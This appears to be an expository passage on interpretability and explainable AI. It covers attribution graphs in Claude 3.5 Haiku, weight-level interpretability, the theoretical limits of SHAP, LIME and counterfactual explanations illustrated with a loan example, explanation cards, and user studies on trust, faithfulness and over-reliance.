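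In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that replaces a model's neurons with more readable units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million units, but training penalises activity, so only a few hundred are active at any token. Researchers also call these units features, although they are quantities inside the network rather than facts about a case, such as Ana's savings. Many of these internal features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas, and the researchers label them by looking at the passages that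 activate them.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model, which is a global surrogate with modest fidelity. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Those prompts were fairly demanding because the researchers had excluded those on which the original was very confident.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other. They also add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLPs' output. These corrections force the replacement's final output to match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

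With the attention patterns fixed, each internal feature has a linear effect on the ones after it. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. These effects are the arrows of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active internal features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, much as the lender's formula adds the effect of debt to the other terms.

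A full graph can have millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simple diagram.

Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route.

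The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed Texas and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for the intermediate step, much stronger than a plausible diagram alone.

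The explanation is still local, because the attention patterns and corrections come from one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a simple approximation of a curve around one point, which may be far off elsewhere. They also found that when they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

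Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one position instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but it omitted the only interesting part, which was how the model had picked out 1945 as correct.

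### Satisfying insight

Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that this share is hard to quantify, and that even in the successful cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The researchers who developed the method also judged whether its graphs were satisfying. They did not define "satisfying" or ask outsiders to judge, and they chose which prompts to try. The figure is therefore an estimate of how often experts felt they had learned something. The researchers were candid in reporting it, and it is useful to anyone considering the method, but another laboratory could not check it or compare its own results with it.

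The interventions are a proper test, and the researchers labelled and grouped the features before running them. But an intervention tests particular arrows, usually for whole groups of features at once, and doesn't reveal how much of the computation is missing. Ameisen and colleagues also show that a satisfying label can be wrong. From ordinary text, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they saw that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could discover the mistake because arithmetic has a complete list of cases, which a concept like a harmful request doesn't have.

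A quarter is plenty for discovering mechanisms that nobody had suspected, but it may not be enough for checking that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warned that failing to find a problem would be only weak evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss it.

### Connections that hold across prompts

Researchers can also use the transcoder to look beyond single prompts. Each internal feature reads one fixed pattern from the network and writes another to it, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature's output matches the pattern another feature reads. This number, called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. A complete table of virtual weights would be a step towards a wiring diagram of the replacement model.

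Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to understand. Millions of features share the same limited space, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them, which the researchers call interference. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of the senseless ones, but the result depends heavily on which texts the researchers use. The approach worked best for addition, where they considered only features that were active on sums. There, features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, feed features for the final digit of the answer, and a separate path estimates the size of the sum.

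Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, followed this up with a model small enough to measure thoroughly, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Its largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection therefore makes the predictions worse whenever it has any effect.

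Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight affects the output and, for samples of weights, whether it improves the predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect did almost no harm. However, writing out every connection had expanded the model to about 331 million virtual weights, and tens of millions of those that remained were useful. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights might be enough to keep 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million, more than the original model has parameters. They suspect the remedy is to choose better parts, since other ways of filtering these parts are unlikely to do much better.

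Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for better parts in the model's parameters. They split each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, and train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. Switching off the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must have little effect on the output. An adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that would change the output most. This requirement is far stricter than matching outputs on ordinary text, and it should make it safer to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

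They applied the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many pieces had a recognisable function, and the researchers changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing one piece by hand. But they traced only a few behaviours in detail, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her", and they write that a full picture will require much more of this analysis and depend on automation. Kimi K3 has about 42,000 times as many parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B, which has roughly eight billion parameters, but recovering particular mechanisms is still well short of explaining the whole model.

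Another possibility is to train language models that are easier to interpret, which would extend Rudin's approach to language. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The part of the network that performs a simple task was about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary models with similar prediction error. According to Turner and colleagues, others have found that making the weights sparser reduces capability, and that small, readable circuits can still misrepresent what the model does.

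Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights in such models have a short explanation that holds over all the text the model is meant for. Their test is much more exact than "satisfying insight". They remove a weight and record where the predictions change, and a language model then writes a short program describing those places. If the description is right, restoring the weight only where it applies should repair nearly all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should repair almost none. The score is

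min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

where recovery is the share of the damage repaired in the first case and inverse is the share repaired in the second. A weight passes if its description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. In one model, for example, a weight mattered mainly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

On fresh text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. So most of the nonzero weights still lack a short global explanation, even in small models designed to be readable. For the weights that pass, the explanation covers when they matter, but not what they do or how they work together. In Merry and colleagues' terms, this is partial structural coverage and no compositional coverage.

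Automation has advanced faster for attribution graphs. The system in *ADAG* (2026) traces a graph, groups its nodes and describes the groups without human help. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping and found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text completions and had a language model pick out those worth a person's attention. This removes much of the manual work, but each graph still explains only one prompt.

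## How much an explanation of one prediction reveals about the model

Ben has the same score as Ana, but her explanation is no use to him. Savings would have got her the loan, but they would leave his score at 0.4 because he has no job. The LIME fit to Ana and her neighbours, 0.4 + 0.5·S − 0.2·D, gives Ben's current score correctly, but it is unreliable for advising him because it wrongly predicts that savings would raise his score to 0.9.

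Readers often use an explanation of one prediction to draw conclusions about other inputs. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who sees how much each feature contributed to a patient's score and takes this as a guide to what would happen if one of the features changed. The explanation may not support that conclusion, because changing a feature creates a different input.

### Averaging many explanations

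One response is to explain many predictions and combine the results. Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values across predictions and treat the result as the feature's importance to the whole model. These are the figures for the eight loan applicants.

| Feature | Size of its SHAP value | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.1875 for people with savings, 0.0625 for the rest | 0.125 |
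| Savings | 0.1875 for people with jobs, 0.0625 for the rest | 0.125 |
| Debt | 0.1 for everyone | 0.1 |

Debt looks nearly as important as savings, although it never changes a decision. The averages are right about scores, so part of the trouble is that they measure effects on the score, not on the decision. If the lender computed SHAP values for the decision instead, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the average for debt would drop to zero and the averages for job and savings would be 0.25 each. But these averages still wouldn't show how the model combines the features, because they would be exactly the same for a lender who approved anyone with a job or savings and for one who approved only people with exactly one of the two.

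A model can depend on a feature even when that feature's average SHAP value is zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, yet the function depends on that feature. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel out a real effect.

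To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the explained cases include such combinations. If a feature's SHAP value is then zero everywhere, the model ignores the feature. If the average is small, dropping the feature changes little. They proved a version for KernelSHAP that holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly. The lender wouldn't need to shuffle, since all eight combinations already occur.

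### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with a class F of functions that the recipient considers possible. For a model f and an input x₀, they define two smaller classes:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with the same explanation at x₀

The difference between the two is what the explanation has ruled out. Suppose an applicant knows only that the lender decides from the three answers. Each of the eight combinations of answers could lead to approval or refusal, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible decision rules.

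| What the applicant learns | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 256 |
| The lender refused Ana | 128 |
| The refusal, and that savings would have reversed it | 64 |
| The refusal, and that the lender refuses everyone without savings | 16 |

The anchor in the last row rules out more than the counterfactual does because it gives the model's prediction for four combinations, including Ana's own, while the counterfactual gives it for only two.

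A counterfactual can rule out more rules if it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would reverse the decision. If Ben learns only that a job and savings together would get him the loan, 64 rules remain. If the lender adds that no smaller change would work, Ben also knows that none of the three possible single changes would get him the loan, and only 8 rules remain. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual with this guarantee strong and one without it weak. In practice, programs usually search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so people receive weak ones.

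With continuous features such as income, there are infinitely many rules, so counting them no longer works. Günther and colleagues instead draw a random sample of inputs and compare the outputs that each class of functions could produce on it. An explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, F_predict allows outputs on the sample that F_explain does not. This is a low standard, because settling the model's behaviour in a tiny region around the input is enough. But a true explanation can still fail it. If the lender explained Ana's score of 0.4 by repeating that the model gave her 0.4, the explanation would rule out no functions that the score had not already ruled out.

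Their theorems assume continuous features. Most of the common methods fail unless the recipient already knows that the model is simple.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the score in each feature at the input) | any differentiable function, even with limited slopes | the slopes are limited and also change at a limited rate |
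| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | the model is a tree with a known limit on its depth |
| Anchor, precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | the model is a tree with a known limit on its depth |
| Anchor, precision 1 | – | the model is a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the model is a tree with a known limit on its depth, or the score changes at a limited rate and the recipient learns the counterfactual's score |
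| Strong counterfactual | – | the model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The negative results all use the same idea. For any finite sample of other applicants and any choice of scores for them, a flexible enough function can produce those scores and still give the required prediction and explanation at x₀. To match a gradient, the function needs the right slope only in a region around x₀ too small to contain anyone in the sample. A weak counterfactual only adds one more point for the function to pass through. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions in 5% of its region, and a deep tree can place them wherever the sampled applicants are.

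SHAP can be satisfied in this way too, although it uses outputs from across the whole population. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A random applicant almost never has exactly the same income or savings as Ana, so a deep tree can give the sampled applicants any scores without changing her SHAP values.

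Limits on the model prevent this. A decision tree with at most K yes-or-no questions on any path has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so it cannot fit an arbitrary sample. A limit on how fast the score changes is even easier to use. Suppose the lender measured savings as an amount, the counterfactual scored 0.7, and the score changed by at most 2 per unit of distance. At a distance r from the counterfactual, the score would be at least 0.7 − 2r. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve any application within a distance of 0.1. If one unit were €10,000, Ana could miss the recommended savings by €1,000 and still get the loan. To work out this margin, she needs to know the counterfactual's score as well as the limit. If she knew only that the lender would approve the counterfactual, she couldn't count on any margin, because the score might be exactly 0.5.

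Günther and colleagues show that the negative results still hold when someone collects any finite number of explanations, such as averaged SHAP values. For anchors, this is true only if they do not overlap. These results are compatible with the guarantee for shuffled data, because someone who learns that a model ignores debt knows which feature to drop but still does not know what score the model gives to any particular applicant.

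The theorems concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. An explanation that fails the test could still be evidence that some kinds of behaviour are much more likely than others, and Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can help with exploring data or finding bugs. A lender is unlikely to use a model that reverses its decisions at arbitrary points, but Ana can't check this, and a bare counterfactual wouldn't reveal it. Gradients are uninformative even for much less erratic models, such as functions that stay very close to a straight line, because a tiny wiggle can have any slope.

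Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, note that the more complex a function is, the smaller the neighbourhoods in which simple explanations fit it. They measure this fit by testing the explanation for one input on another nearby. They prove that a model that fits its training data should also predict well on new data if its explanations are accurate over wide, overlapping neighbourhoods. Explanations that carry over well are therefore a sign of a simple model. However, their bounds on the model's error on new data become too loose to be useful when there are many features.

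### Small changes to one feature

Ana may only want to know whether slightly increasing one input would raise her score, rather than how the model works in general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods can't reliably answer even that question.

The family consists of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions plus the model's average output equal its output for the input being explained, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

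A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Completeness then forces the contribution to be

f(x) − average of f

If an applicant's score and the average score are both 0.4, the feature's contribution is zero. This holds whether the score rises steeply, falls or stays flat as the feature increases near the applicant's value, because the model's outputs elsewhere can always keep the average at 0.4. So a contribution of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant, and a positive contribution doesn't show that increasing the feature would raise the score.

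In the general theorem, somebody uses the attribution to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that the score rises or that it falls. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every method in the family,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin reaches the same limit. The theorem assumes that the baseline data extend beyond the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the model could behave in any way near the input and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as a reasonably large neural network can.

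Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case figures, so attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues first looked at averages over a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for a range of baselines, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, all the methods were about as good as guessing, although this may be a harsh test because each feature was a single pixel.

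They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This can take little computation. With thirty yes/no features, it takes only thirty runs to find every feature that, if changed alone, would reverse one applicant's refusal.

### When explaining the whole model is easier

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that explaining the whole model can take less computation than explaining one prediction. They look for a set of features that settles the decision with at least a chosen probability, where removing any of the features would bring the probability below that level. For one applicant, such a set is much like an anchor. For the whole model, the probability is the same measure of relevance that Koriche and Bounia use, which compares pairs of applicants who match on the set.

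Adding a feature to the set can lower an anchor's precision, as it did when the search tried adding Ana's job, but it never lowers the global measure. Each added feature splits the applicants into smaller groups, and on average the decisions within those groups never become less uniform.

A simple procedure therefore works for the whole model. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes whichever matters least, as long as the probability stays high enough. Once no single feature can be removed, no combination can be removed either. For one prediction, the procedure may stop too early, because removing two features together might keep the probability high enough even when removing either alone does not.

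Bassan and colleagues proved that computers can find such global sets efficiently for decision trees with independent features. The same is true for any model that runs efficiently, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset stands in for the population. No efficient method exists for finding the corresponding local sets unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Finding the smallest set is harder. For a fixed dataset with independent features, a step-by-step search finds a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, but no efficient method can guarantee any such factor for local sets.

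Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed dataset covers a negligible share of possible inputs when there are many features, so the chosen set may miss how features interact. Their method covers every combination. Its running time grows moderately with the number of features but steeply with the size of the explanation. The local problem remains hard in that setting too.

These are worst-case results about explanations with guarantees. A LIME fit or a weak counterfactual is quick to compute but has no guarantee. The global answer also may not be what an applicant needs, since Ana would not learn from the set "job and savings" that savings alone would get her the loan.

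### Explanation cards

The lender can examine its own model, so it could tell Ana how much her explanation reveals about it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should state which conclusions it supports. Many of the researchers behind the informativeness theorems also wrote this paper.

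They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and says that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year for two years. By then she will be 34 and better paid, so she won't match the counterfactual even if her balance is exactly $14,000. Her plan works only if the model also approves people who differ from the counterfactual in these ways. She may also assume that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt, which is another claim about the model.

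Their sample card for a loan applicant comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records, with amounts in German marks (DM).

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and advice | Refused for having no savings; open a savings account and save 100 DM |
| What stays valid | More than 100 DM also works; housing and other credits make no difference |
| What may break it | Opening a checking account, or changes in other features such as job or number of dependants |
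| Who else it covers | Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings |

The condition about the checking account is strange, and someone who has just started saving might well open one. The applicant would have had no warning of this condition from the counterfactual alone.

Mathematically, the card adds a box of inputs, either around the counterfactual, where the model approves everyone, or around the applicant, where the same change works for everyone. A counterfactual is uninformative without a box, but either box makes it informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. A guarantee that more savings never hurt is not enough by itself, because it covers only a single line of inputs, and a random applicant almost never falls on that line.

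A card for Ana could read: "Savings will get you the loan, with or without debt, as long as you keep your job. The same is true of anyone else who has a job and no savings." This would have warned her against leaving her job before reapplying. It also gives the model's decision for four of the eight combinations, which leaves 16 possible rules instead of the 64 left by the bare counterfactual.

The SHAP card is more complicated. For a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease, the provider plots the SHAP values of the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient. It then varies each patient's features one at a time, such as age, and adds a band showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the band is narrow, the SHAP values roughly describe how the prediction depends on age. In one example, the SHAP values seemed to show that risk rose with age, but the patient's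 predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the age. The band was very wide, so the card would have revealed the problem.

Cards answer the mathematical objection because they supply the missing knowledge about the model. But even a tiny box makes an explanation informative, so how much a card helps depends on the size of the box, which the card has to state. Finding the box may also be difficult. In a decision tree, every final answer corresponds to a box whose borders a program can read off, but a neural network has no ready-made boxes. The band on the SHAP card comes from tests on 50 patients and isn't guaranteed to hold for others. Rudin might also object that a lender with a small decision tree could simply show applicants the tree.

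Ana would still have to trust the lender's calculations and read the card correctly, and the card would become useless if the lender changed its model before she reapplied. Günther and colleagues cite research in which people found counterfactuals that covered a region easier to understand, but they have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings.

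## Accepted, understood and faithful explanations

Anyone who tests explanation cards on real applicants has to choose what to measure. They could measure whether Ana likes her card, finds it believable, uses it correctly or checks it against the model. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as several experiments have found.

### Four ways to judge an explanation

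Acceptance means a person considers an explanation good enough. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how satisfied they are, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks, whether or not it is true, and researchers also measure it with ratings. The two usually go together, but someone could believe an explanation and still reject it as too vague to help them.

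Understanding is the ability to use an explanation correctly. Researchers usually test it by asking people to predict what the model will do with a new case. They call this simulatability, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a measure of how useful an explanation is. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler task, in which people checked whether an output was consistent with the input and the explanation. The outputs were recipes and medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them down much more than repeated terms did.

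Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model produced its output. The most direct test is to delete or change whatever the explanation cites and run the model again. If Ana was refused because she has no savings, changing the input to show some savings should change the decision, and it does.

Now suppose a clerk tells Ana that her job was the reason. She has just started in a business known for layoffs, so she finds this plausible and accepts it. But the explanation is false, because her score would still have been 0.4 without a job.

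A faithful explanation can also fail to convince. The lender could truthfully tell Ben that savings alone would not have raised his score, and he might dismiss this as absurd because he assumes lenders prefer people with savings. If the lender showed him the formula instead, he might believe it but misunderstand it. He could see the 0.5 next to the S, for instance, and conclude that savings would get him the loan. People can also predict a model's output correctly from a false explanation, as with the rule about car owners, who all happened to have jobs and savings.

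Accepting an explanation is also different from accepting the decision. Ana might agree that the lender refused her because she had no savings, but think this is unfair to someone with a steady job. Ben might have expected a refusal and not mind it, but not believe the reason he was given. A survey that measures only whether applicants are satisfied can't distinguish these reactions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use prediction to measure faithfulness. An observer predicts the model's outputs for inputs similar to the original one, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation's score is

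(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation corrected every mistake, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

Suppose an observer knows only that the lender refused Ana, and so predicts a refusal for everyone else. If the observer then hears that the reason was her lack of savings, they predict approval for everyone who has savings. If they hear instead that the reason was her job, they predict approval for everyone without a job.

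| Applicants to predict | Correct without an explanation | Correct after "no savings" | Correct after "her job" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 who differ from Ana in one answer | 2 | 3 (score 1) | 1 (score −1) |
| The 6 who differ in one or two answers | 4 | 5 (score 0.5) | 1 (score −1.5) |
| All 7 others | 5 | 5 (score 0) | 1 (score −2) |

The false explanation scores badly everywhere, while the true one scores perfectly on applicants similar to Ana but is useless across all applicants, because it leads the observer to expect approval for people who have savings but no job. The score therefore depends heavily on which cases the researchers pick. Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real datasets and allowed differences in at most two features.

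Tests that change one thing at a time have a different weakness. Ben needs both a job and savings, but these tests would make it seem that neither matters.

### Empty explanations

In the classic experiment on empty reasons, reported in 1978 by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go first at a copying machine. When the request was small, adding that one had to make copies worked about as well as giving a real reason, even though everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. When the request was larger, the empty reason no longer helped.

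Researchers call such reasons placebic. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that Eiband and colleagues tested them in a prototype food-recommendation app. The placebic explanations increased people's trust and sense of understanding about as much as real ones did, but the study was small.

Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger experiment with chess puzzles. Online participants first practised on up to ten puzzles, with a program recommending the best move whenever they made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got a useful one instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help and scored higher for solving them quickly and with few mistakes.

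| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The 96 people who answered the closing survey were about equally satisfied in all three groups, and those with useful explanations didn't rate them as more explanatory than the others did. But the group with useful explanations did significantly better on the test than the group with empty ones. A researcher who relied only on the survey would have concluded that the explanations made no difference.

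The experiment confirms only part of the earlier findings. Participants found empty explanations no more satisfying than none, perhaps because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. The group with useful explanations also did not do significantly better than the group with none. Only 70 people remained in the test results after the researchers removed unfinished and careless attempts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured whether people had learned some chess, which only indirectly measures whether they understood the program.

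A system can also get high ratings when its explanations contain errors. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a diabetes model by running methods such as SHAP and having a language model write up the results. Of 20 students and researchers who tried it, more than 90% said it helped them trust the AI. But an automatic check of 170 written explanations scored them only 25% for faithfulness to the results they were supposed to report. The check is imperfect, and the participants rated only samples of the explanations. Still, they could not have noticed a discrepancy without seeing the original results. Errors can enter when SHAP describes the model and again when the language model describes SHAP's output.

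### Misleading explanations and trust

A misleading explanation can hide exactly what people would object to in a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model from rules for judging which defendants would be risky to release on bail. Some of the rules used race and gender. The researchers had a program search for a second set of rules that made nearly the same decisions, never mentioned race or gender, and included things that experts consider relevant, such as previous failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice who were shown the second set as an explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than those who were shown its actual rules.

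The misleading rules would do well on a prediction test. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation that matches every decision can mislead people, because other features can stand in for race and gender, as car ownership stood in for a job and savings. Changing only a defendant's race and rerunning the model would expose the deception, but an expert who has only the explanation can't do this.

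Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built misleading explanations, so their result shows what a dishonest developer could achieve, not how often ordinary explanations mislead people. It also shows that experts' trust is poor evidence of faithfulness when the developer controls what the experts see.

In a more recent experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people reviewed loan applications with advice from two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important features and 4.22 when people could question the system. People also accepted the worse model more readily if they could interpret its reasoning. But the study had only 15 participants for four kinds of explanation, so its results justify little more than running a larger experiment.

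### Following the model's advice

Trust matters most when somebody acts on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) deals with people who make decisions with a model's help, such as a clerk who can overrule the lender's program. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore counts four outcomes separately: following correct advice, following incorrect advice, overruling correct advice and overruling incorrect advice.

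The share of correct decisions can be a misleading measure of whether explanations help. Suppose the lender's program gives correct yes/no advice 80% of the time, and a clerk follows 70% of it, chosen at random. The clerk then decides correctly in 0.7·0.8 + 0.3·0.2 = 62% of cases. If persuasive explanations lead the clerk to follow 90% of the advice, still at random, this rises to 74%. The explanations seem to have helped, but the clerk is no better at spotting mistakes and would be right 80% of the time by following all the advice.

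Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem throughout the earlier research. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system that gave explanations, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw highlighted words or a written argument.

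People working with the system did better than people or the system alone. But explanations did not help significantly more than showing the system's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced this over-reliance somewhat. Bansal and colleagues then tried explaining the alternative answer only when the system was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

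Recent results mostly agree. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, while confidence rose over the course of the task. The experiment was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics. Participants knew the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done better by following its answers.

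Some exceptions suggest when explanations can help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, whereas links to sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. It also describes experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The explanation "no savings" meets this condition because a clerk can compare it with a bank statement in seconds, but a list of thirty SHAP values doesn't, since nobody could verify it without running the model.

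According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. The paper proposes offering supportive explanations when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a doubtful user will read them more critically.

### Whether people prefer local or global explanations

Sunny cites earlier research in which users often found local explanations, which cover a single prediction, more intuitive because they concern personal outcomes. Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods*, expected AI novices to prefer local explanations too, but their results were more complicated.

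Sixty students were told that a university's AI system had rejected an applicant named Mary for graduate school. They rated four explanations on 7-point scales for understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and satisfaction. Two were local explanations, one from LIME and one from SHAP. The other two were a global SHAP summary and a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

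The partial dependence plot ranked first overall, LIME second, and both kinds of SHAP explanation last. The AI novices, who made up 60% of the group, also liked the plot but disliked the global SHAP summary, while the more experienced students liked both. So the novices had no general preference for local or global explanations. How an explanation presents information seems to have mattered more than how many cases it covers, although four explanations are too few to be sure.

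The ratings also don't show whether anyone could use the plot. For the loan model, a partial dependence plot for savings would rise from 0.3 for people without savings to 0.55 for people with them. This is correct on average, but savings would raise Ana's score by 0.5 and Ben's by nothing. Both could find the plot clear and still misjudge their own prospects.

### Explanations of random networks

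Researchers can also find explanations too convincing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the fish's brain seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested, and with enough places, activity in some will match the photographs by chance.

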